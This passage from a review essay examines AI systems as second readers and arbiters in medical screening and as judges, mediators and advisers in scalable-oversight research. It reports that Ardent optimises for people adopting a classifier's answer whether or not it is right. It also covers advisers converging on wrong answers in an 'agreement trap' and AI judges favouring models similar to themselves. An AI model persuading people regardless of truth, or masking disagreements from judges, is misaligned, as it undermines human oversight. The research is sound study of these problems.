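A programme can keep both human readers and let the AI trigger an extra review. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach in the GEMINI study, which included 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The usual readers and arbiters worked without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against a recall but the AI recommended recall, two or three arbiters reviewed the mammogram again with the AI's marks. The AI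 could therefore lead to extra recalls but could not prevent any.

This happened for 1,345 women, or 12.4%. The arbiters recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Earlier arbiters had dismissed four of the 11 without seeing the AI's marks. The other 44 women recalled did not have cancer, and reading work increased by about 6%.

About 63% of the extra reviews took no more than half a minute, and roughly 90% took no more than a minute, which is about the average for an ordinary reading. This casts some doubt on the assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, at least for flags that only the AI has raised, though each GEMINI review involved more than one person. The most common reason for not recalling a woman, in 54% of cases, was that her earlier mammograms looked much the same. De Vries and colleagues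 don't yet have the three years of follow-up that would show how many of the 1,290 women they did not recall had cancer.

To offset the extra work, the researchers simulated a second use of the AI. If the first reader and the AI both advised against a recall, the AI would count as the second reader, and a human would read all other mammograms a second time. Together with the extra reviews, this would have found 10.4% more cancers than routine screening and reduced human readings by up to 31%. The reduction would be 31% with one arbiter per extra review, 25% with two and 19% with three, so the panels that GEMINI used would have saved less. Employees of the AI's maker were among the authors, but the analysis took place in a workspace that kept it independent of the company.

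German radiologists tested a similar arrangement in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026). The AI acted as a third reader for 15,356 women, and its flags went to the same consensus conference as the radiologists'. Cases discussed rose from 1,403 to 2,264, and recalls from 689 to 838. The conference found ten additional cancers. All nine invasive ones were of a type with a relatively good outlook, while four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

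We can compare what three panels did with the cases that only the AI flagged for recall. For GEMINI, these include cases that one human reader had also flagged but an arbiter had dismissed.

| Study | Cases | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per 100 cases | Cancers per 100 recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries and colleagues | 1,345 | 55 (4%) | 11 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Dembrower and colleagues | 1,886 | 86 (5%) | 19 | 1.0 | 22 |
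| Lehnen and colleagues | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 1.2 | 7 |

The German conference recalled these women at about four times the rate of the other two panels but found only slightly more cancers per case, and there were so few cancers that this difference could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because the studies used different AI systems and thresholds. Still, it suggests that a panel that recalls more of the AI's cases may find few additional cancers.

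### Simulated arbiters

In all the arbitration studies described so far, people looked at the images and ruled on the AI's flags. Many other studies use recorded opinions instead, so they can include far more women but don't show how an arbiter would respond to the AI.

Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, simulated AI as the second reader for 275,900 mammograms from the UK and Hungary. When the AI and the first reader disagreed, the simulation used the original arbiter's decision, or the original second reader's decision if the case had not originally gone to arbitration.

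Under this rule, the AI cannot cause a recall if both original readers cleared the woman. When the AI flags her, it disagrees with the first reader, but nobody arbitrated at the time, so the second reader's decision to clear her stands. As a result, only 27 of the 111 interval cancers that the AI flagged (24%) led to a recall in the simulation.

In the London study, real arbiters, who could see the AI's marks, overruled the AI on 28 of the roughly 37 interval cancers it had flagged, so they also kept about 24% of them. The two studies used different AI systems and different women, so the match may be partly a coincidence, but it gives no sign that seeing the marks helped the arbiters to recognise these cancers.

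In the simulation, the arbitration rate rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Sharma and colleagues estimate that AI would reduce the overall workload by 30% to 45%. The lower figure applies if arbitrations take up to four times as long as ordinary readings.

Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first reader with an AI system for 257,671 Danish mammograms. When a case needed arbitration but had not originally received it, they simulated a decision using the original arbiters' sensitivity and specificity. The arbitration rate rose from 2.9% to 4.0% when the AI's threshold was set to match the first readers' specificity, and to 5.1% when it was set to match their sensitivity, so the choice of threshold affects the arbiters' workload. The simulated decisions may be more or less accurate than real ones, because arbiters may not handle disputes with an AI system as they handle disputes between two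 radiologists.

The same method works outside breast screening. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) simulated it with 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists had labelled each photograph for three diseases. The AI and one specialist read each photograph, and another specialist's stored label settled any disagreement. This gives the same result as a majority vote among the AI and the two specialists.

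Replacing one of the three specialists with the AI reduced the number of human readings per photograph from between 2.00 and 2.10 to between 1.02 and 1.11. Accuracy hardly changed for diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins. For age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina on which the specialists often disagreed, sensitivity was 84.5% with three specialists and 84.2%, 91.6% or 95.0% with the AI and two specialists, depending on which two took part. Specificity fell slightly with the AI, but never below 97.8%.

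Arbitration corrected the AI's false alarms much more often than its misses. For macular degeneration, it removed 64% to 94% of the false alarms, depending on the specialists, but recovered only 3% to 30% of the cases the AI had missed. A majority vote can correct a miss only if both specialists see the disease.

The comparison also favours the all-human arrangement. When the three specialists agreed, their label counted as the truth, so the study couldn't detect mistakes that all three had made. Some of the authors worked for VUNO, which makes the AI system.

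The next table lists the arbitration rates. For the Swedish and German trials, the rate is the share of women whose cases went to the panel.

| Study | Arbiters | What the AI did | Rate without AI | Rate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, disagreements only | Real, on old cases | Replaced a reader | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Warren and colleagues, every proposed recall | Real, on old cases | Replaced a reader | 11.3% | 13.8% |
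| Dembrower and colleagues | Real, in live screening | Added a reader | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Real, in live screening | Added a reader | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Simulated | Replaced a reader | 3.3% | 12.3% |
| Elhakim and colleagues | Simulated | Replaced a reader | 2.9% | 4.0% or 5.1% |
| Baek and colleagues, macular degeneration | Simulated | Replaced a reader | 5.7–10.3% | 6.8–11.2% |
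| Baek and colleagues, blocked retinal veins | Simulated | Replaced a reader | 0.2–0.3% | 7.3% |

The last row shows the effect of a very sensitive threshold. The specialists almost never disagreed about blocked veins, while the AI raised 492 false alarms, and nearly all the new arbitrations dismissed these.

### Prospective trials

The live studies in Sweden, Germany and Aberdeen had real panels but kept both human readers, so their results for replacing a reader are calculations. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and the AI would have found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the panel made its decisions after both radiologists and the AI had read the mammograms. With one radiologist absent, it would have had one fewer opinion to consider and might have ruled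 differently.

The Swedish MASAI trial, a randomised trial of about 80,000 women, tested AI mainly as an allocator. The AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the radiologists could also see the AI's marks. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and AI reduced reading work by 44%. These results are better than those in London, where AI replaced a reader, but the two studies differ too much to show that using an allocator is better than using an arbiter.

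Warren and colleagues hope their findings will inform the British EDITH trial. A live trial of replacement would need to time the arbitrations, since the estimated savings depend heavily on how long they take. It would also need to follow the women until their next screening round, because most of the cancers the London arbiters wrongly dismissed were found only after a clear mammogram.

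## AI systems as arbiters, mediators and evaluators

The time human arbiters spend on disagreements limits how much a screening programme can save with AI, which is a reason to have computer programs settle them instead. Programs are cheaper, and Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had one AI model grade proofs for about 0.16 US cents each. Researchers have put programs between two disputing sides in several ways, but none of the programs in the table has the authority to rule on a dispute between a human and an AI system.

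| Program | The two sides | What the program receives | What it produces | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation selector | A person and an image classifier | The classifier's answer and the person's earlier decisions | Explanations of the classifier's answer | The person |
| Mediator | A human seller and an AI buyer | Their messages and priorities | Suggestions | The two sides, who must agree |
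| Second grader | A human grader and three AI judges | A proof and a reference solution, but neither verdict | A new grade | Nobody, because the grade served only for research |
| Auditor | Rules learned from past decisions, and medical research | The rules and published papers | Advice to keep, reverse or refer each rule | Clinicians, in the proposed system |
| Judge | Two AI advisers | Their arguments | An answer | The judge |

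### Explanations that change a person's mind

*Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations* (Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) describes an early example called Ardent. A person gives an answer, and then a classifier gives its own. If the two differ, Ardent shows the person explanations of the classifier's answer, one at a time, until they make a final decision. They can keep their first answer, adopt the classifier's or choose a third.

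Ardent relies on a simple model of persuasion. After each explanation, the person's belief in an answer becomes proportional to

previous belief × q,

where q measures how strongly the explanation points that person towards the answer. Suppose someone gives two answers a 50% chance each. An explanation with a q of 10 for one answer and 1 for the other raises the first to 10/11, or about 91%.

These values are unknown at the start, because different people find different explanations convincing. Ardent keeps a large set of guesses about them, each with a weight. For each new case it draws one guess at random, favouring those with more weight, and shows explanations in the order that guess implies. It then gives more weight to the guesses that made the person's final decision likely. The person is never asked which explanation helped. This method, called Thompson sampling, mostly repeats what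 has worked but still tries explanations whose effect is uncertain.

Ardent's formal goal is to maximise how often the person ends up with the classifier's answer, whether or not it is right, so it is more like an advocate for one side than a mediator. Chan and colleagues say that an ideal program would work out who is right and warn the person when the classifier is probably wrong. Ardent doesn't attempt this and can only show explanations drawn from the classifier's workings, in the hope that an explanation of a wrong answer will look like nonsense.

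Their simulation could not test that hope, because the simulated clinicians could be persuaded only to give the correct treatment, and only in the group of patients they found hard. They treated that group correctly 50% of the time and another group 90% of the time, while the program's strengths were the reverse. Accuracy in the hard group rose from 75% to 95% as Ardent learned which of two explanations worked.

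The user study was a better test. Thirty-two volunteers classified 70 small, blurry images, including many chosen because people or programs get them wrong. The explanations highlighted important parts of the image, showed similar images, or covered just enough of the image to change the classifier's answer.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 50.0% |
| People alone | 72.5% |
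| People with their favourite type of explanation | 75.7% |
| People with explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| People with Ardent | 83.4% |

People who always accepted the classifier's answer would have scored 50%, so the participants must have rejected many of its wrong answers. They also viewed 31% fewer explanations with Ardent. The result is promising, but each arrangement had only about 11 people, and the figure for people alone pools everyone's first answers. If the people in the Ardent group happened to be better at the task, their skill would explain part of the gain. The averages also don't show how often people abandoned a right answer because of Ardent.

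### A quarrel over a refund

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested a neutral mediator. Each of the 164 human participants played a seller, and GPT-4o played a buyer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The two sides argued about a refund, the bad reviews they had posted about each other, and apologies. Some sellers had no mediator, some had a human mediator recruited online, and some had an AI mediator.

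The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each message, a small model rated from one to ten how much the dispute needed intervention. If the rating was above seven, GPT-5 wrote a message. GPT-5 had information on how much each side cared about each issue, so it could look for trades. The buyer gave 57 of 100 points to a refund and 14 to keeping its review online. Suppose a seller gives 80 points to having that review removed and 10 to avoiding a refund. If the buyer gets the refund and removes the review, the two sides gain a total of 57 + 80 = 137 points. If the seller keeps the money and the review stays, they gain only 24.

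The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trades than the human mediators did. The evidence that they led to better deals where good trades were available was only marginally significant. The human mediators were novices with a page of instructions, so the experiment can't show how the AI would compare with professionals.

This is a real case of a program mediating between a human and an AI system, but the two sides wanted different things and there was no correct answer to find. A deal that both sides accept is a success in such a dispute, whereas a diagnosis that a dermatologist and a program agree on can still be wrong.

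### Forty disputed proofs

Grayzel's study comes closer to arbitration. Three inexpensive AI models judged 1,000 attempted proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each model received the problem, a reference solution and the attempt. A proof passed if all three models passed it. Their combined verdict differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs.

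A stronger model, GPT-5.5, then graded 40 of the 121 without seeing the human's grade or the AI judges', so it wasn't choosing between them. Grayzel recorded which of the two its grade agreed with.

| Dispute | Proofs graded again | With the AI judges | With the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges passed, human failed | 25 of 45 | 10 | 15 |
| AI judges failed, human passed | 15 of 76 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 of 121 | 18 | 22 |

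The result of 22 to 18 does not show who was right, because nobody knows how often GPT-5.5 was right. If the human is right in a share h of the disputes and GPT-5.5 in a share r, then GPT-5.5 should land on the human's side in a share

h × r + (1 − h) × (1 − r).

Very different situations give the same 55%.

| Human right | GPT-5.5 right | GPT-5.5 on the human's side |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100% | 55% |
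| 75% | 60% | 55% |
| 25% | 40% | 55% |

Chance could also produce a split of 22 to 18, since coin flips would favor the human at least this strongly about a third of the time. The sample also included a larger share of the disputes of the first kind than of the second. Weighting the two kinds by how often they occurred lowers the human's share to about 52%.

The grading scale caused some of the disputes. Human graders could give any mark from 0 to 7, and a pass required at least 6. The AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7. For 32 of the 45 proofs that they passed and the human failed, the human's mark was 4 or 5. An AI judge that thought such a proof was mostly right had to choose between 1 and 6. GPT-5.5 used the same prompt, and when it agreed with the human that one of these proofs should fail, it gave a 0 or a 1, which was on average almost three marks away from the human's mark.

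Its written reasons often depended on one technical decision, such as whether a student may cite a well-known theorem without proving it. The answer depends on what the competition allows, so greater mathematical skill can't settle it. The organisers could settle it by writing a rule.

### Auditing the rules for donated kidneys

A program can review the rules that decide cases instead of reviewing each case. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to kidneys from deceased donors in the United States. Organisations offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority. The kidney deteriorates until someone accepts it, and nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient. An organisation can save time by offering a kidney out of order, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

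Two models were trained on past offers to predict whether anyone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. If p is the probability of acceptance, staying in sequence has a penalty of 1 − p, because the kidney may go to waste. Leaving the sequence has a penalty of 0.5p, because it may be unfair and unnecessary, so staying is better when p is at least 2/3. A model decides only if its whole 99% confidence interval lies on one side of that threshold.

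Pollack and colleagues call the next step the Arbitrator, though it settles differences between the two models, not between a model and a human. If both models reach the same decision, or only one reaches a decision, that decision stands. If they conflict or neither decides, the kidney goes to a person, so this step also works as an allocator. In testing, it settled 20,181 of 21,574 kidneys (93.5%), and a more complex model stood in for the person on the rest.

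The auditor, an AI agent based on GPT-6, then chose 20 papers and guidance documents and compared the models' 113 rules with them. It advised keeping 62 rules, referring 43 to physicians and reversing eight. The approach is attractive mainly because a physician could check 113 rules far more easily than 21,574 kidneys.

All eight reversals would keep in sequence kidneys that the rules would send out of sequence. One concerns kidneys with a good overall quality score but a high level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when kidneys are injured. The auditor cited studies in which such kidneys did about as well as others after transplant. But the rule predicts whether hospitals will accept the kidney, not how well it will work. In the past, hospitals accepted between 16% and 53% of these kidneys within 100 offers. At a 35% acceptance rate, the expected loss is 0.65 for staying in sequence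 and 0.175 for leaving it. Unless hospitals change their habits, the reversal could waste good kidneys. The same studies could equally support offering these kidneys quickly to a hospital willing to use them.

Pollack and colleagues acknowledge, for a similar rule, that a reversal makes sense only if clinicians' behaviour follows the research. They also note that the studies behind two other reversals covered only kidneys of much lower quality.

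The researchers evaluated the audit by applying its advice to the test kidneys. The models had settled 20,181 of these, of which 17,471 (87%) could still be automated and the rest would go to people. The auditor referred 32% of the kidneys that only one model had decided, compared with 10% of those that both had. These figures measure how much work people would have to do, not whether the advice was good, and the researchers leave clinical validation to later work. They had also told the auditor to prioritize rules based on creatinine, which accounts for six of the eight reversals, so it may have found the problems that its instructions pointed to.

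### Getting two AI advisers to agree

Much of the research on AI judges studies disputes between AI systems to find out how a person could supervise systems that know more than she does. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker AI system picks the winner. This could help the judge find the right answer if refuting a lie is easier than telling one. But each side gains by being persuasive, and a weak judge may not be able to tell whether a persuasive argument is sound.

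Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the two advisers try to agree instead. Their method borrows from human mediation, but no separate mediator takes part. Each adviser follows fixed instructions to read the other's argument, list every point of conflict and note who has the better case on each. The aim is to find the crux, the premise or step on which the dispute depends. Each adviser then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. Once they agree, or after five rounds without agreement, a judge reads their final positions and decides.

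One of their examples asks for a step in making 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7. One adviser suggests 3 + 3 = 6 and the other suggests 3/7. The crux is whether each adviser's calculation uses all four numbers, which a judge can check even if they couldn't have solved the puzzle. The first adviser gets to 24 with 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7, while the second adviser's (3 + 3/7) × 7 uses all four.

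The researchers tested the method on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions for which exactly one of two advisers had the right answer. The judges were two much weaker models.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without advisers | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Judge picks a winner after a debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent arguments | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
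| Advisers try to agree, then the judge decides | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always follow the more accurate adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Trying to agree worked much better than debate, but on average it did not beat the simple rule of always siding with the stronger adviser, which is also the baseline for the arbiter in the mole example. The second pair did beat that rule, but by less than three points, which could be due to chance. The method is more useful when nobody knows which adviser is stronger. In another test, with advisers that were right about equally often, it averaged about 59% accuracy, while following either adviser would have given 50%.

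The judge hardly mattered. Its accuracy is roughly

share of cases where both advisers end up right + q × share where they still disagree,

where q is how often the judge picks the right side. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the advisers agreed in 607 of 619 cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in all but two. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap". The published accuracy rates imply that it happened in more than a third of cases. Every one of these questions began with a disagreement, which told the judge that somebody was wrong. In those cases the discussion removed the warning and left the error.

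The advisers rated their confidence as low, medium or high, but these ratings would not have helped the judge to spot the traps. The published scores imply that GLM-4.6 chose "high" about 96% of the time when it switched to a wrong answer, and about as often when it switched to a right one.

### Human and AI judges of debates

People may be better than weak AI models at judging debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

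Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Hearing the other side therefore seems to matter, although people who read a debate still chose the false statement about two times in five. Weighted voting among several people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The AI judges had less to gain because they often knew the answer already. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most AI judges gained little or nothing. Having more of them judge the same debate did not significantly help either.

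These results don't contradict those of Jiang and colleagues, who used only AI judges and much harder questions. But they suggest that a debate that fails to help a weak AI judge might still help a person.

Both studies examined disputes between AI systems, so they apply to disputes between a human and an AI system only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for willingness to change an answer. GPT-4o adopted the other adviser's answer in 86% of its moves, while clinicians in the knee study often kept a wrong answer after seeing the AI's right one. The AI advisers could also put their whole case in writing, which human experts can't always do. A dermatologist may notice that a mole looks wrong without being able to say why, and a judge who reads only arguments would give her opinion too little weight.

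### Errors that AI systems share

Another weakness of an AI arbiter is that it may make the same mistakes as an AI system involved in the dispute. In the first mole example, an arbiter trained on the same images as the program might side with it in all 20 disputes and so add nothing. Suppose a less similar arbiter sides with the program on 13 of the 14 disputed moles the program got right and on 4 of the 6 it got wrong. The arbiter settles 15 disputes correctly, so its 20 rulings raise the clinic's score only from 88 to 89.

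Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options to choose from, models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying the arbiter from another supplier is therefore sensible but not sufficient.

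Grayzel's three AI judges show how large the effect can be. According to the published error rates, DeepSeek's model wrongly passed about 10% of the 659 proofs that the human graders had failed, OpenAI's about 18% and Google's about 28%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have passed the same bad proof about

0.10 × 0.18 × 0.28 × 659 ≈ 3 times.

It happened 45 times. The coarse marking scale explains part of the gap, and in some cases the human may have been wrong. But 13 cases remain after excluding the 32 proofs that the human marked 4 or 5. A majority vote of the three judges matched the human on 86.3% of all proofs, while the best single judge matched on 87.3%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have matched on about 93%.

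Random errors are easier to deal with. One of the judges, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the human on between 83% and 88% of the same 200 proofs in four runs, so a side that lost could sometimes win by asking for another ruling. Requiring three runs to agree before passing a proof raised its average agreement with the human from 85% to 89%, but repetition can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

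Discussion among similar judges may spread errors. When Carro and colleagues had AI judges from the same model deliberate, judges in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. The opposite happened in panels of different models.

An arbiter may also favour answers that resemble its own, which researchers call self-preference. Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to theirs, even after allowing for accuracy. Grayzel looked for the same bias by having a DeepSeek model grade proofs from three AI systems. It was stricter than the human experts with all three, with a pass rate 2.8 percentage points below theirs for proofs by another DeepSeek model, 4.8 points below for Google's and 6.9 points below for OpenAI's. Self-preference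 would produce this order, but the smaller gap amounts to about three proofs.

Removing names from a human–AI dispute might not prevent this, because the arbiter could still respond to a familiar writing style. GPT-5.5 avoided the problem in the 40 disputes because it saw neither side's verdict, but this also meant it couldn't learn from either side's reasons. A clinic could test both approaches, removing names and hiding verdicts, on past cases of moles with known biopsy results. It would need to count separately how often the arbiter supports the dermatologist when only she was right.

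## Who appoints the third party and who answers for its decisions

Even if an arbiter passes such a test on past moles, a patient whose biopsy it refuses may want to know who chose the arbiter and what she can do if it is wrong.

### What an arbiter needs besides accuracy

An arbiter should have no financial or personal stake in the outcome. A doctor who rules against a close colleague, for example, risks the friendship.

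The arbiter needs access to the evidence, including evidence that one side would prefer to withhold. When the UK's exam regulator used an algorithm to set grades in 2020, the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it. EDPS reports that the society faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement.

Someone must also carry out the arbiter's ruling. If the clinic can ignore it, the arbiter is only another adviser. The arbiter should give reasons that other people can check. For example, a reader can check "the lower edge is ragged" against the photograph, but cannot check a score of 0.7 that way. The patient also needs an appeal process that can overturn a decision before it causes harm.

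These requirements can conflict. The doctor with the best access to the evidence may work in the same department as the dermatologist, while an outsider with no stake may see only the photograph.

### Four choices of arbiter

Suppose a hospital asks four parties to name an arbiter for the 20 disputed moles in the earlier example, five of which were melanomas. The results are invented.

| Who chooses | Arbiter | Right answers | Missed melanomas | Needless biopsies |
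|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program's vendor | A newer version of the program, which always agrees with the old one | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| The employer | A senior doctor who has to keep the cost of biopsies down | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| The dermatologist | A colleague who always agrees with her | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| The patient | An outside doctor who orders a biopsy if either side suspects melanoma | 5 | 0 | 15 |

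None of the four has to be dishonest. The vendor may believe that its newer program is the best judge available, and the dermatologist may trust the colleague who trained with her. The employer's arbiter misses the most melanomas, but it is the only one more accurate than the program. A hospital that chose purely by accuracy would therefore pick that arbiter, which also suits its budget.

The hospital could have all four parties agree on a list of arbiters before any dispute arises, draw one at random for each case, and pay the same fee whichever side wins. EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that includes fixed terms or rotation for people in supervisory roles, so that they don't grow close to the organisation they supervise. Even with an independent arbiter, the hospital still has to decide how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to avoid one missed melanoma.

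Some people may prefer an AI arbiter because it has no friends or career to protect. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Albania's government said it had appointed an AI agent as its minister for public procurement, as part of anti-corruption reforms. But a program can serve its maker's interests even if it has none of its own. An arbiter that can't be bribed can also repeat the errors of the system it is checking, as the vendor's newer program does when it misses the same three melanomas as the old one.

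### The regress objection

If the human and the AI system need an arbiter because both make mistakes, the arbiter seems to need one too, since arbiters also make mistakes. The second arbiter would need a third, and so on without end.

The objection slightly misstates why the clinic calls an arbiter. The clinic has two answers and can act on only one. A single arbiter gives a single answer, so no new conflict arises. It is still fair to ask why this third fallible opinion should count for more than the first two.

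An arbiter that makes different errors can offer a useful extra opinion, but this is a poor reason to let it overrule an earlier decision. Suppose two arbiters are each right in 80% of disputes, independently of each other, and the second can replace the first one's ruling. The second will correct a wrong ruling in 16% of disputes and overturn a right one in another 16%, so on average the appeal doesn't make rulings more accurate. The American judge Robert Jackson made a similar point about the Supreme Court in 1953, when he wrote that the justices were infallible only because they were final, and that a court above theirs would reverse many of their reversals.

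Voting works better than layering, as long as the voters don't all make the same mistakes. In the table below, each arbiter is again right 80% of the time. In the last column, 10% of disputes involve a mole that misleads every arbiter.

| Arbiters voting | Right if errors are independent | Right if 10% of moles mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
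| Very many | Nearly 100% | 90% |

Going from three arbiters to five takes 200 more rulings per 100 disputes. This prevents between four and five errors if the arbiters err independently, but only about two if they share a blind spot, as AI models often do. At some point the errors prevented no longer justify the extra rulings, which gives the clinic a practical reason to stop adding arbiters. To get past 90% in the last column, it would need a new kind of evidence, such as a magnified image, rather than more people looking at the same photograph.

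Another reply is that the arbiter has more time. A dermatologist with a full waiting room might give a mole one minute, while an arbiter who sees only the fifth of cases in dispute can give it ten. EDPS describes two ways of having a second person check a decision. In the sequential version, the second person reviews the first one's decision, which allows reflection but lets the first opinion influence the second. In the parallel version, both judge the case without knowing the other's answer. Extra time helps mainly if the arbiter uses it to find something new. The London arbiters often had earlier mammograms to compare, yet they still dismissed the AI's flags in 93 women who had cancer.

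The remaining argument for a final ruling is that it is worth having even when it may be wrong. The patient gets no biopsy while the hospital keeps reviewing a disputed mole, so endless review has the same effect as ruling the mole harmless. A final ruling could at least order the biopsy. This argument is strongest when the ruling is final only on the evidence so far. If the arbiter refuses a biopsy and the mole has grown three months later, the patient should be able to ask for a new ruling.

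Biopsy results also help stop the regress, because they measure an arbiter's accuracy without relying on another person's opinion. A dispute about values has no such result, so a second arbiter could only add another preference.

Laux proposes having fallible bodies check one another, instead of seeking an overseer who needs no oversight. He calls this institutionalised distrust. As EDPS summarises it, an organisation must justify using the system at all, several people share in decisions, each body has a narrow mandate, courts can review the outcome, and the public can see how supervision works and how well it has performed in tests. An appeal panel reviews the arbiter, a court can review the panel, and published records let outsiders judge both, so the checks form a loop instead of an endless chain of overseers. The approach is vulnerable to a bias that all the checkers share. EDPS cites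 a study suggesting that it may fail in an organisation whose unwritten norms are themselves biased, and Laux says that it can't guarantee a risk-free AI system.

### How responsibility spreads among three parties

Suppose the dermatologist suspects melanoma, the program classifies the mole as harmless, and the arbiter sides with the program. A year later the cancer has spread. The dermatologist can say the arbiter overruled her, and the vendor can say its program only advises. The arbiter can say he saw only a photograph, and the hospital can say everyone followed the procedure.

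The usual rule for tools does not clearly settle who is responsible here. As Leibo and colleagues describe it, the operator is responsible when a machine works as specified, and the maker is responsible when it does not. This program worked as specified, since even a good one misses some melanomas, but its operator, the dermatologist, disagreed with it.

Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) warn in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that even with only two parties, neither may take responsibility for a difficult case, because the analysts who design an algorithm and the decision-makers who use it may each believe it is the other's job. In their running example, a delivery company manager who plans a route by hand rarely finds the shortest one, which leaves the driver some slack. An algorithm can remove that slack. If it does, the driver's day gets harder, even though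 neither the analyst, who was only asked for a short route, nor the manager, who only accepted one, decided that it should.

An arbiter can widen this gap. The program's designers may assume that a dermatologist will catch moles partly covered by hair, the dermatologist may assume that the arbiter will ask for a better photograph, and the arbiter may assume that one of the others has already looked under the hair.

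Bellenguez and colleagues also use a scheme that divides decision-making into three components. A moderator frames the question and moves the process along, a generator produces the options, and a decider picks one. An arbiter who must choose between "biopsy" and "no biopsy" for a mole is only a decider. If the best course was to photograph the mole again in six weeks, whoever left that option out shares responsibility for the decision.

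One way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have changed. The vendor would answer for the cut-off it set and the weaknesses it knew about, and the dermatologist for reporting what she saw. The arbiter would answer for ruling without asking for evidence he needed. The hospital would answer for choosing the arbiter and for the time and information it gave him. A patient can't be expected to work out these shares, so it would be fairer for the hospital to compensate her in full and then settle with the others.

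Without such a rule, the blame may fall on whoever acted last, which could easily be a human arbiter. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

### Whether an AI arbiter can be accountable

Leibo and colleagues argue that people accept a judge's rulings because judges are accountable. The law binds them, losing parties can appeal, and a judge can be held responsible for misconduct or gross errors. They ask how anyone could reproduce this accountability for AI agents that act independently.

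A hospital could reproduce part of this arrangement by giving an AI arbiter written rules and letting patients appeal its decisions to a panel of doctors. Personal responsibility is harder to reproduce, because the threat of losing a licence or reputation doesn't deter a program.

Leibo and colleagues suggest making some AI agents legally answerable for practical reasons, whether or not they are conscious. Their model is maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it caused when its owners are out of reach. An AI agent might similarly have to register and hold money or insurance against the damage it causes. One obstacle is that a sanctioned agent could copy itself and obtain a new identity, much as a failed company can reopen under another name. They also imagine an AI system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and that keeps ruling after its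 owner has died. It might work well for years, but if it or the world then changed, nobody would be there to correct it.

The proposal suits such ownerless systems better than it suits a hospital, which can be found and made to pay. Leibo and colleagues object that owners may escape liability by saying they could not foresee what their AI would do, but a hospital could prevent this by accepting liability for every ruling in advance. Their proposal could also let companies shift blame onto AI agents with little money. All four researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops AI and has an interest in who pays.

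Compensation is only part of accountability, however. A patient who loses may want someone to explain the ruling and admit any mistake, and a payment from an insurance fund doesn't provide that. This is a reason for a named person to adopt each important ruling of an AI arbiter, but only if that person has the time and evidence needed to reject it if it is wrong.

### Meaningful human control

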